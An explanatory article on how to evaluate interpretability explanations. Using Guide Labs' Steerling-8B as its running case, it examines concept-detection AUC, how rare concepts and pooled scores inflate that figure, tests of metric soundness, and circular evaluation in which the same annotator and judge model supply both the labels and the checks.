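# How to judge whether a model's explanations are any good: concept detection scores, circular evaluation and the missing standard

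## What counts as an explanation, and the separate questions a score can answer

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained machine-learning model computes. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through dozens of layers, and produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the scores are good, but nobody decides what each of those numbers is for. Researchers can read every number in the network while it runs, but they don't know what most of them mean.

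An explanation is any account someone offers of why a model produced an output or what some part of the model does. It might be a sentence, a label, a percentage or a passage with some words shaded. Because an explanation can be convincing and wrong, the people who build explanation methods usually publish a score as well. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release post for the language model of that name, reports 96.2% AUC for detecting named concepts in text. (AUC measures how reliably a score ranks texts that contain a concept above texts that don't.) That figure is high, but what it is evidence for depends on which claim about the explanation is in question.

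### Four kinds of explanation

Input attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical paper on Steerling-8B, gives an example in which a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The display shades each word of the question by how much it influenced a passage of the answer. To compute the shading, the software starts with the word blanked out, restores it in small steps, and adds up the output score's response at each step.

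Another kind of explanation is a label on a single unit. A unit is any part of the network that yields one number per input, such as a neuron. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the now common way of getting the label, in which researchers collect the passages on which the unit's number is highest, show them to a second language model, and ask it for a description. In the paper's illustration, the passages mention someone's childhood memories and the rewarding side of a career, and the label is "Personal experiences or opinions".

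A concept bottleneck lists the named concepts that the output passed through, with an amount for each. For the savings question, Guide Labs shows "Risk and Danger" at 0.017 and "Investing and Capital Markets" at 0.011. "Small Number Representations", which is harder to guess, is lower down at 0.0085.

An explanation can also be a reason written in free text. The familiar case is chain of thought, where a chatbot writes out some reasoning (one company can fail, so spread the money) before it gives its advice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a newer variant, in which one copy of a model is trained to describe the model's internal activity in prose and another copy is trained to rebuild the activity from the description. The training rewards good rebuilding but, as the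 researchers point out, does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true to the model. In their tests, the descriptions still became more informative as training went on.

### Where the names come from

Probes, sparse autoencoders and concept bottlenecks all end with a human word attached to a quantity in the network, but they differ in when the word is attached.

To build a probe, a researcher starts with a concept, such as cats, records the network's activity on texts with and without cats, and fits a simple classifier that separates the two groups. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons, whose activity averages [0.8, 0, 0.35] on cat texts. Those averages define a direction. The researcher scores a new text by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching number in the direction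 and adding the results. Activity of [0.7, 0.1, 0.4] scores 0.70, while [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08. The probe is fitted after the model is trained, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to use that direction.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a concept first. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few active features from a very large set. Researchers use these features because single neurons make poor units. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. After training, a language model usually names each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. One well-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

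In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020, researchers name the concepts before training. Each training example is labeled with the concepts present in it and the right answer. The network has to compute concept scores first and then derive its answer from them, and training penalizes both wrong concept scores and wrong answers. The named quantities therefore lie on the path to the output, which a probe or an SAE doesn't guarantee.

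All three rely to some degree on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and that idea has limits. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that pushed a language model towards four different tasks when he added it at four different strengths, so a name that fits such a direction at one strength would be wrong at another.

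### Steerling-8B in outline

Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model with 8 billion parameters. It generates text by filling in masked positions a block at a time, whereas most language models write one token after another. Its explanations depend on a layer called the concept module, between the body of the network and the output layer.

At each position the body of the network passes on a list of 4,096 numbers; call it *h*. From *h* the module computes a score between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 concepts whose names Guide Labs fixed in advance, and for each of 101,196 "discovered" concepts that the model works out for itself in training. Every concept also has its own vector of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each vector by its concept's score and adds up the results, which gives a sum *k* for the named concepts and a sum *u* for the discovered ones. Whatever part of *h* remains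 is the residual, *r* = *h* − *k* − *u*. The output layer then receives

*k* + *u* + *r*

and because that layer is linear, the score of any candidate token splits into an amount from each concept plus an amount from the residual. After the last stage of training, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any one position.

The split is exact, as Guide Labs says, because the residual is defined as what the other two parts leave over. The three parts therefore add up to *h* whatever the concepts mean, and would still do so if all 33,732 names were shuffled at random.

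The meaning has to come from the training. An annotation model labelled the training text with the named concepts, passage by passage, and the training penalty pulls the scores towards those labels. The discovered concepts have no labels, so Guide Labs names them afterwards from the tokens that each vector promotes most. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one concept that covers British spelling and another that covers the word "you" in six languages.

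### Five questions

Someone who says that a named concept explains an output may be claiming any of several things:

1. Detection: does the unit's value rise when the concept is present?
2. Use: does the output depend on the unit?
3. Naming: is the name accurate?
4. Coverage: how much of the output do the named concepts account for?
5. Informativeness: does the reader learn anything new from the name?

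The answers to these questions can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A bank's model adds up points from each loan application, and the bank refuses anyone with more than 10 points. One unit in the model is named "financial stress" and takes a value between 0 and 1. The bank's staff have marked by hand which of 1,000 old applications came from people in money trouble.

Suppose the unit's value is high on nearly every marked application and low on nearly every other, but the model multiplies it by zero before adding it to the total. The unit is an excellent detector, but the bank could delete it without changing any decision. Conversely, a unit whose values are pure noise could have a weight of 8 points, so that it affects decisions without detecting anything. David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, describes the same gap in Persuasion's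 *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* when he reduces his field to two questions about a network: "what does it know, and what does it use?"

A unit can have the wrong name even when it passes the tests for detection and use. Suppose the unit named "financial stress" actually responds to the time an application was submitted. In this bank's records, people in money trouble often apply after midnight, so the unit's values still separate the marked applications from the rest fairly well, and the unit has a large weight. A nurse who works night shifts and has healthy savings then applies at 2 a.m., and the bank refuses her, giving "financial stress" as the reason. Leakage is a milder version of this fault, in which the unit encodes the named concept but also encodes something else.

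Or let the name be accurate and the weight small. The unit adds 0.3 points to a total of 12, and the other 11.7 come from units that nobody has named. The explanation is true and leaves out nearly everything. (The midnight unit might supply 11 of the 12 points, which would be high coverage under a false name.)

Suppose the unit does track money trouble and supplies 11 of the 12 points. If the applicant's letter opens by saying that he has missed three mortgage payments, a loan officer learns almost nothing from the name "financial stress". She may be glad to know that the points didn't come from his postcode, but she learns that from the 11 out of 12, not from the name. From the zero-weight unit, by contrast, she might learn something about the applicant but nothing about why the model scored him as it did. A value of 0.9 on an application that looked sound to her might send her back to the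 bank statements, where she finds a run of small loans she had overlooked.

Real measurements separate in the same way. Feldhus and Kopf recount how Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 name every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and then had a language model predict each neuron's activity from its name. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or better on a scale that ends at 1. All 307,200 had names. (A low score may be the predictor's fault, or the neuron may have no single meaning to name.)

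Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* helpfully tracks four measures instead of combining them into one: how accurately the module detects concepts, how distinct the named and discovered parts are, what share of each prediction passes through the module, and how well the concept vectors match their labels. Detection, coverage and naming therefore each have a measure, but the coverage measure needs care because it counts discovered concepts together with named ones. The release post puts the module's share at over 84%. The share from the 33,732 named concepts must be smaller, but the 84% alone is not enough to calculate it.

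In Guide Labs' own trials, on versions with about a billion parameters, these measures moved independently. When the company compressed the discovered concepts' vectors, the module's share fell from about 0.90 to about 0.80, while the match between named vectors and their labels stayed the same. The residual is a starker example. Two months before the release, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design without one. Leaving out the residual raises the module's share to 1.0, because the prediction then has no other source. It also made the model markedly worse at language, and the company kept the residual, remarking that the perfect score did not indicate a better decomposition.

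### Faithfulness and plausibility

The two main older terms for this are plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". For the midnight unit, the label "financial stress" is plausible, because it is the sort of reason a bank would have, but it is unfaithful. The label "applied after midnight" would be faithful, but many loan officers would not believe it.

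Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge cannot check this by reading the explanation more carefully. People who understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility.

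They add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will fail to match the model on some inputs, so a single counterexample proves little. It is more useful to know for which tasks or kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to act on. They also don't accept that a model is inherently interpretable just because its designers say so. Researchers once made that claim about attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a language model draws on each earlier word, and later work cast doubt on it.

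Steerling-8B is such a model, and Guide Labs sets out five conditions for the claim. The concept must be part of the computation that produces the output. Its stated contribution must predict, within a set tolerance, how the output score changes when someone alters the concept. The alteration must be of a kind that occurred in training. The name must describe what the concept's variable encodes, and the concepts together must account for at least a set fraction of the prediction. The bottleneck's arithmetic guarantees that the concepts are part of the computation, and it makes the predicted effect exact for changes made at the bottleneck itself, but only evidence can show whether the names are accurate. None of the five conditions concerns what the reader already knew, so a library of 33,732 accurate names for things visible on the page could meet them all.

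## Concept detection AUC: what it measures and what it leaves out

Of the five questions, Guide Labs has its most quotable number for detection. Its release post gives Steerling-8B an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts (the company's term for its 33,732 named concepts) on held-out validation text, which the model didn't see in training. The post gives no other information about detection. To judge how good 96.2% is, a reader has to start with what an AUC measures.

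### A count of pairs

Take one concept and a set of texts. The texts that contain the concept are the positives and the rest are the negatives. The unit gives every text a score. Now pair each positive with each negative, and award one point whenever the positive has the higher score and half a point whenever the two tie. The AUC is the number of points divided by the number of pairs:

AUC = (1 / *PN*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ( 1[*sᵢ* > *sⱼ*] + ½ · 1[*sᵢ* = *sⱼ*] )

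Here *i* runs over the *P* positives, *j* runs over the *N* negatives, *s* is a text's score, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four negatives score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 12 positive-negative pairs. The positive at 0.9 scores higher than all four negatives, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two and ties with one. A tie counts as half, so the total is 9.5 out of 12 and the AUC is 0.79.

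An AUC of 1 means that every positive scores above every negative. A unit that gives every text the same score gets 0.5, and a unit that scores texts at random gets 0.5 on average. The name "area under the curve" refers to the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives above each possible cut-off against the share of negatives above it. The area under this curve equals the share of points in the pair count.

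AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all of a unit's scores by 1,000 would leave its AUC unchanged. In Steerling, though, a concept's score multiplies the concept's vector, so the same division would remove nearly all of the concept's contribution to the output.

An AUC for "Risk and Danger" compares that concept's scores across many texts. It also doesn't measure how the concept compares with others on a single text, which is what the list beside Steerling's answer shows the user. A concept with an AUC of 1 could still score lower than 32 other concepts on the passages that contain it. It would then contribute nothing, because at most 32 named concepts contribute at any position.

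### Details missing from the 96.2%

The release post leaves out details that a reader needs to interpret the figure: who or what supplied the labels, how many of the 33,732 concepts the test covered, and whether the test scored single tokens or whole passages. It also doesn't specify whether Guide Labs computed an AUC for each concept and averaged them, or pooled all the scores and computed a single AUC.

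Ismail and colleagues gave some of these details two months earlier, in their post on the previous design. They measured detection by "segment-level AUC against ground-truth annotations", so they scored passages rather than tokens. The annotation model labels chunks, which are passages of a few sentences, and marks only the concepts that are present, so a missing label means "unknown" rather than "absent". An AUC requires negatives, so they presumably treated unlabelled chunks as negatives. The earlier post doesn't give the number of concepts or the averaging method either, and Guide Labs may have changed the procedure before February.

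The choice between tokens and passages matters because Steerling produces a score at every token, and somebody has to turn those into one score for the chunk. In training, Guide Labs uses the formula

chunk score = 1 − Π (1 − *kₜ*)

where *kₜ* is the concept's score at token *t* and Π multiplies over all the tokens in the chunk. If the token scores were independent probabilities, this would be the probability that the concept occurs at least once.

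If every token in a 150-token chunk (the company's usual threshold for web text) has a score of 0.01, the chunk scores 0.78. A chunk with one token at 0.7 and the rest at zero scores 0.70, so the faint trace spread over the whole passage outranks the one clear mention. Length also raises the score, and 256 tokens at 0.01 (the threshold for mathematics and code) give 0.92. If each chunk instead took its highest token score, the order would reverse, with 0.70 for the clear mention and 0.01 for the other two. The same model could get quite different AUCs under the two rules, and Guide Labs doesn't state which rule produced the 96.2%.

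### Rare concepts

One of Steerling's named concepts is "Infant feeding nutrition". In an invented example, 10 chunks out of 10,000 are about this concept, and each of those 10 has a lower score than 3.8% of the other 9,990 chunks. The AUC is then 0.962.

A cut-off low enough to catch all 10 chunks that contain the concept also flags about 380 chunks on other subjects. Precision, the share of flagged chunks that contain the concept, is then 10 out of 390, or about 2.6%.

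If 5,000 of the 10,000 chunks were about infant feeding, the same 3.8% would be 190 false alarms among 5,190 flagged chunks, and precision would be 96%. The AUC would still be 0.962, because each pair contains one positive and one negative chunk, however many there are of each.

An AUC of 0.962 can also come from a detector that raises few false alarms. If nine of the 10 positives in 10,000 chunks outscore every negative and the tenth outscores only 62% of the negatives, the AUC is again (9 × 1 + 0.62) / 10 = 0.962. A cut-off just below the ninth positive's score then catches nine of the ten with no false alarms. Most people would accept this detector and reject one with a precision of 2.6%, even though both have the same AUC.

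Most of Steerling's concepts are far rarer than 10 in 10,000. In its technical paper, Guide Labs describes a sample of 2.93 million chunks with 12.2 million concept assignments, or about four per chunk. With 33,732 concepts, the average concept therefore appears in roughly 1 chunk in 8,000. The annotation model assigned labels more freely, with 4.93 million on 597,000 chunks, or about 1 chunk in 4,000 for the average concept. Individual concepts vary widely around those averages. Even in a set of 2.9 million chunks that the company deliberately enriched with rare concepts, the common ones appeared tens of thousands of times. For a concept present in 1 chunk in 8,000, a cut-off that lets through 3.8% of the negatives produces about 300 false alarms for each correct hit.

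### Pooling and the predictor that never looks at the text

Combining many concepts into one score creates a separate problem. Suppose concept A is present in 50 of 100 chunks and concept B in one. A predictor that has learned only these base rates outputs 0.50 for A and 0.01 for B on every chunk.

On A alone every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.50, and the same happens on B alone. Now put all 200 scores in one pool. There are 51 positives and 149 negatives, which make 7,599 pairs:

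- The 50 positives for A each outscore the 99 negatives for B, for 4,950 points.
- The 2,500 pairs within A all tie, for 1,250 points.
- The 99 pairs within B all tie, for 49.5 points.
- The one positive for B loses to all 50 negatives for A, for no points.

The total is 6,249.5 points, and the pooled AUC is about 0.82. All of the gain over 0.50 comes from A being common and B being rare.

A larger vocabulary can make this worse. Suppose there are 1,000 chunks, and ten concepts each occur in half of them while 990 concepts each occur once. The same kind of predictor then gets a pooled AUC of about 0.91. Steerling's library has many more concepts than that and a wide spread of base rates. If Guide Labs pooled its scores, the right comparison for 0.962 is the pooled AUC of a base-rate predictor on the same validation set, which could be well above 0.5. The release post neither suggests nor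 rules out that the company pooled them.

Averaging one AUC per concept avoids this, since a constant predictor gets 0.5 on every concept, but rare concepts cause other problems. A concept with no positives in the validation set has no AUC, so the evaluator has to leave it out, which is one reason to ask how many concepts the test covered. If a concept occurs in 1 chunk in 8,000, a validation set of 100,000 chunks would contain only a dozen or so positives, so the concept's AUC would depend on where a few passages happened to rank.

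A high average can also include many concepts with low scores. If 90% of the concepts had a perfect AUC and the other 10% had 0.62, the mean would be 0.962, and more than 3,300 of Steerling's names would belong to units that barely detect anything. A histogram of the per-concept values would show whether there is such a group.

Guide Labs' other detection measure, the concept loss, has the same weakness. It adds −log *p* for each concept that is present and −log(1 − *p*) for each one that is absent, where *p* is the predicted probability, so a perfect predictor would get zero. The company reports 0.002 for Steerling. (Its formula sums over all concepts, but a value this small only makes sense as an average per concept.) A predictor that assigns every concept a probability of 1 in 4,000 on every chunk would have an average loss of about 0.0023 if the labels occur at that same rate. Its loss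 is low because nearly all the labels are "absent", and it always gives "absent" a high probability. The comparison is rough, since the validation text may have more or fewer labels per chunk, but it does mean that 0.002 can't count as good on its own.

### Testing the scores themselves

A more general way to find what a score can miss is to deliberately damage a correct explanation and see whether the score falls. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) did this for 18 scores.

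They first put the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies into a common form. Each method uses a list of the unit's values on a set of inputs, a second list that records whether the proposed name fits each input, and a formula that compares the two lists. The methods differ in the formula, in who or what decides whether the name fits, in the size of the pieces (a whole text, a token, a pixel), and in the choice of inputs. The common form shows that some methods measure less than they seem to. For example, research on image models commonly shows people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asks whether the name fits, which measures only recall.

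"Recall" and "precision" need care here, because they swap places depending on which list counts as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the truth and the name as a prediction of it. In their usage:

- Recall is the share of the inputs that activate the unit which the name fits.
- Precision is the share of the inputs that the name fits which activate the unit.

In the infant-feeding example, the roles were reversed, with the label as the truth and the unit as the predictor. The 2.6% called precision there would be recall in their paper.

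Two other common scores, IoU and F1, don't depend on the direction. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of inputs on which the unit is active and the name fits, divided by the number on which at least one of these holds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank competing names in the same order.

The researchers illustrate the difference with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the first three, so its correct name is "pet".

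| Proposed name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for all the other names. Recall is perfect for "animal" as well as "pet", so it can't be used to detect a name that is too broad, and precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it can't be used to detect one that is too narrow.

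Their two tests extend this to any score. The Missing Labels Test starts from the correct concept for a unit and deletes a random half of its labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. Either change makes the explanation worse, so a sound score should fall. A fall counts only if it exceeds 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale, and a score passes if it falls for more than 90% of units in every version of both tests. They tested units from eight settings in vision and language, including the concept units of bottleneck models and the outputs of probes, and also simulated ideal units that matched their concepts perfectly.

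Five of the 18 scores passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together around their averages, and cosine similarity does the same without subtracting the averages. AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against recall. Like AUC, it uses every cut-off, but precision compares false alarms with correct hits, whereas the ROC curve compares them with the huge number of negatives.

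Two versions of AUC appear among the 18 metrics. What Oikarinen and colleagues call plain AUC treats the unit's activity as the truth and the label as the predictor, and their "inverse AUC" does the reverse. Detecting a concept in text means predicting the label from the unit, so Steerling's 96.2% is an inverse AUC in their terms. The two versions fail opposite tests. The percentages below are the shares of units for which the score fell as it should.

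| Score | Labels halved: real units | Labels halved: ideal units | Labels doubled: real units | Labels doubled: ideal units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (unit as truth) | 94.96% | 100% | 59.18% | 60% |
| Inverse AUC (label as truth) | 52.81% | 60% | 99.99% | 100% |
| F1 | 93.68% | 100% | 99.82% | 100% |
| Pearson correlation | 99.41% | 100% | 99.92% | 100% |
| AUPRC (unit as truth) | 95.61% | 100% | 99.46% | 100% |
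| Inverse AUPRC (label as truth) | 99.15% | 100% | 95.58% | 89.54% |

Plain AUC fails when the labels are doubled, and inverse AUC fails when they are halved. AUPRC in Steerling's direction falls just short of the 90% threshold on ideal units, but the researchers call it borderline because it fails only when exactly half the inputs contain the concept. Steerling's concepts are far less common than that.

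A small example shows why inverse AUC behaves like this. In a set of 10,000 chunks, a perfect unit is active on exactly the 10 that contain its concept. If five of the 10 labels are deleted, five active chunks count as negatives and tie with the remaining positives. They are only five of 9,995 negatives, so inverse AUC falls from 1 to 0.99975. If 10 wrong labels are added instead, the unit is inactive on half of the 20 labeled positives. Those 10 chunks tie with every negative, and inverse AUC falls to 0.75. F1 falls to 0.67 in both cases.

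A unit could therefore reach Steerling's figure even if its name is much more specific than what it detects. Suppose that 770 of 10,000 chunks are about medicine and that 10 of those are about infant feeding. A unit named "Infant feeding nutrition" is equally active on all 770, so it can recognise a medical text but can't tell infant feeding from heart surgery. The 10 positives tie with 760 negatives and outscore the other 9,230, which gives an AUC of 0.962, matching Guide Labs' figure, but an F1 score of only 0.03. We can't tell from the 96.2% figure whether any of Steerling's units are like this.

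The scores fail mainly because concepts are rare. When a concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall passed the Extra Labels Test on simulated units. As concepts became rarer, the drop in the failing scores shrank towards zero. Randomly deleting or adding labels may not resemble the mistakes in real names, so the researchers also replaced the random additions with real broader categories and got nearly the same results.

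AUC does fall in these tests, though by less than 0.001, and even a fall that small could leave the right name ranked first. A second experiment from the same paper tests only the ranking. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose function they already knew, such as the output neuron for a particular class of image, scored each one against many candidate names, and checked whether the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Plain AUC reached 0.77 and inverse AUC 0.76.

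So AUC does give some information about whether a name is right, but several alternatives give more. A metric can also fail a test and still score well. Precision fails the Missing Labels Test outright but reached 0.80 in this experiment, just behind F1. The researchers describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

Even a good metric can give misleading scores if the inputs are poorly chosen. Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's names for the neurons of GPT-2 XL by correlation, which passes both tests on a random sample, but they drew half of each sample from the inputs that activated the neuron most. With that kind of sampling, doubling the labels lowered the correlation for only about 60% of real units, so a name can often be too broad without lowering its score. Some of the few names that scored 0.8 or better may therefore be too broad.

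### The case for AUC

AUC remains popular for reasons that hold up fairly well. It needs no cut-off, whereas F1 and IoU need somebody to decide how high a value counts as active. Steerling's scores vary continuously, and Oikarinen and colleagues found it hard to choose a single cut-off that suited every unit. (This argument favours AUC over F1 and IoU, but AUPRC and correlation don't need a cut-off either.)

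AUC also makes concepts with different base rates comparable. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on any concept, but an AUPRC roughly equal to the concept's base rate. An AUPRC of 0.3 would be worse than guessing for a concept present in half of all chunks and far better than guessing for one present in 1 in 8,000, so AUPRC values are hard to interpret without the base rates.

AUC works better for comparing models than as an absolute score. If the concepts, labels and method of averaging are the same for every model, most of the distortions described above affect all the models alike. Ismail and colleagues used AUC to check whether concept detection got worse as their models grew, and found that the AUC stayed flat.

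The argument for AUC that best fits Steerling is that missing labels barely affect it. Suppose 20 chunks out of 10,000 contain a concept, but the annotation model labelled only 10 of them. A perfect unit is active on all 20. Its precision against these labels is 50%, even though every chunk it picked out was correct, while its AUC is 0.9995. Guide Labs distrusts precision, recall and AUPRC when it evaluates the annotation model because, with positive-only labels, a correct prediction counts as a mistake whenever the label is missing. The company uses those scores to see whether one training run improves on another, and relies on ratings by a language model and by people to judge absolute quality.

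Some researchers face a similar problem when they test a name by generating new images from it and treating every other image in a dataset as a negative, even though some of those images show the same thing. Oikarinen and colleagues accept that a score that barely reacts to missing labels is desirable in this case, but they advise against relying on it alone.

AUC fails the Missing Labels Test because it tolerates missing labels. Deleting half the labels at random simulates a name that is too narrow, but it also simulates an annotator who overlooked half the cases. The labels and the unit's values alone aren't enough to distinguish the two, whatever formula is used. If Guide Labs reported F1 against its existing labels, a reader couldn't tell whether a low score came from names that were too narrow or from incomplete labels.

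Collecting more labels would solve this problem, and doing so for a sample of concepts needn't take much work. In the infant-feeding example with 380 false alarms, someone would have to read the 390 highest-scoring chunks, including those without a label. If most of the unlabelled chunks were about infant feeding, the detector would be much better than its measured precision suggested. If they were about vaccination and heart surgery, the unit would need a broader name.

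## Circular evaluation: when labels, training target and judge share a source

An evaluation is circular when its labels, its training target or its judge are not independent of the explanation being judged. For example, the same annotation model currently supplies both the labels Steerling-8B learned its concepts from and the labels Guide Labs tests it against, so more labels would help only if they came from a different source. A circular score usually still measures something, but often not what a reader would assume.

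### Four ways to go round in a circle

Suppose the annotation model labels every passage that mentions milk as "Infant feeding nutrition", including cheese recipes. The validation text has 100 passages that mention milk, and 40 of them are about feeding infants. A unit that responds to milk matches the labels perfectly and gets an AUC of 1. A unit that responds only to infant feeding fits the label's name better but gets a lower score. It is active on 40 of the 100 labelled passages, and the other 60 tie with the negatives, so its AUC is 0.4 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.70.

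A high AUC against such labels still shows that the model can predict the annotator's labels on unseen text, which it couldn't do if it had only memorised its training passages. But if the same annotator labels all the held-out text, testing on more of it can't show whether those labels match the concept names.

Evaluation is also circular, in a different way, when the metric is itself one of the training losses. A good value on new text then shows that the training worked and generalized. It is weaker evidence for the property the metric is named after, because training may lower the loss in ways that have little to do with that property.

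Evaluation can also be circular when one language model writes the names and a similar one grades them. High grades rule out gross mismatches between a name and the evidence for it, but not mistakes that both models make. If a model names a group of wellness advertisements "Quantum physics" because they keep using the word "quantum", a second copy of the model may accept the name for the same reason.

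Finally, researchers may score a name on the examples they used to write it. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "court", but the ten passages that activate it most are all about tennis. A language model reads them and names the neuron "tennis". The name scores perfectly on those ten passages, which shows only that it summarises them well. In a fresh sample, most of the passages that activate the neuron are about judges and lawsuits.

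### How Atlas makes the concepts and the labels

All four circles appear in Guide Labs' work, mostly because of how it built its concept library. Its pipeline, Atlas, starts with 6.6 million documents (web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers), cut into 44 million chunks. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, an open language model from Mistral AI, writes 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. For example, a passage about how to find rare Pokémon gets tags such as "shiny-mechanics" and "random-generation", as well as tags for its purpose and tone. The company chose this model because it followed the required format over millions of prompts. This stage produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

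The next stage turns tags into concepts. An embedding model converts each distinct tag into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for tags that have similar meanings, and a clustering algorithm sorts the tags into 80,000 groups. "Missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog" should end up in the same group. Mistral then rates each group's coherence out of 10, using tags from its centre, its edge and random places in it. About 17,000 groups fail. Mistral uses 50 to 100 tags to write a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description for each remaining group.

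Merging near-duplicates reduces the library to about 33,600 concepts. Another 126 or so come from fixed lists that the company drew up for tone, demographic references and topics relevant to alignment, bringing the total to 33,732.

In the last stage, Guide Labs trained the annotation model, which is much smaller than Mistral and takes less compute to run. Its training labels came from Mistral's tags. If Mistral tagged a chunk "missing dog", the chunk was labelled with the concept that tag's group became. After training on 2.3 million chunks, the annotation model labelled the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks, and Steerling learned from those labels. The labels, which the technical paper calls "ground truth", are the annotation model's predictions of what Mistral's tags would have implied.

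Mistral also does most of the checking. As a judge, it reads a chunk and a proposed tag or concept and rates how far the one is present in the other:

| What Mistral rated | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Its own tags | 3.62 |
| Concepts inherited from those tags | 3.50 |
| Concepts predicted by the annotator on held-out chunks | 2.94 |

On this scale, 3 means "moderately present" and 2 means "weakly present". Guide Labs counts a rating of 2 or higher as a success, a threshold it describes as intentionally permissive. By that rule, 97.5% of the tags and 98.0% of the inherited concepts succeed. For the annotator's predictions, the paper instead reports that 95.5% of chunks have an *average* rating of at least 2. That would include a chunk with eight predicted concepts, four rated 3 and four rated 1 ("not present").

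The 2.94 matters most for Steerling because it is the average rating for the kind of label used as ground truth in the detection scores. An AUC of 96.2% would then measure agreement with labels that, on average, fall just short of "moderately present". When the ratings are averaged within each concept first, most concepts score near 3.3, so the concepts that the annotator assigns most often must tend to have worse ratings. Guide Labs suggests that the rating dropped from 3.50 because the annotator never saw confirmed negatives in training and can predict only a limited number of concepts in each category.

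The evaluation also reuses some examples. Mistral rated the inherited concepts on chunks whose tags had helped to form the groups. The held-out chunks were new to the annotator, but Mistral's tags for them had also gone into the library. This probably matters little, since each chunk supplied only 10 to 15 of the 500 million tags.

Human raters checked a small part of the work, scoring a sample of 50 chunks for both the tags and the inherited concepts. On matched samples, their ratings were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so Mistral, if anything, scored its own output more strictly than they did. The paper reports no human ratings for the annotator's predictions.

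### The four metrics and the training losses

Set beside what training optimises, Guide Labs' four interpretability metrics look like this:

| Metric | Value after the last training stage | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | Is a training loss |
| Concept independence loss (lower is better) | 1.546 | Is a training loss |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.876 | Another loss pushes it up |
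| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.77 out of 5 | No loss trains it directly in the main run |

The concept loss compares Steerling's concept scores with the annotator's labels. It is circular in two ways, because Steerling was trained to reduce this loss and the labels come from the same annotator used in training. Its value is also close to a rough estimate of the loss for a predictor that knows only the average base rate across concepts. A predictor that knew each concept's own base rate would have an even lower loss.

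The independence loss is supposed to show that the named and discovered concepts carry different information. The formula is

loss = ‖Ψᵀ Φ‖² / (*d*² (*B* − 1))

where Φ holds the named part *k* at each of *B* tokens with the average subtracted, Ψ holds the discovered part *u* in the same form, and *d* is 4,096, the length of each list. The double bars mean squaring every entry of the product and adding up the results. If the two parts never rise and fall together in a linear way, the loss is zero.

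But the loss also depends on how large the two parts are. Halving every number in *u* would cut it to a quarter, although *u* would carry exactly the same information as before. During mid-training, a shorter stage after the main run, the loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546, or 19%, and Guide Labs concluded that the two parts had become more cleanly separated. Shrinking *u* by 10% would produce the same fall. The company changed several things in that stage, including how many discovered concepts can contribute at once, and it doesn't report whether the size of *u* changed. (A further loss, which trains *u* to match whatever the named concepts leave over, should limit how far *u* can shrink in the main run.)

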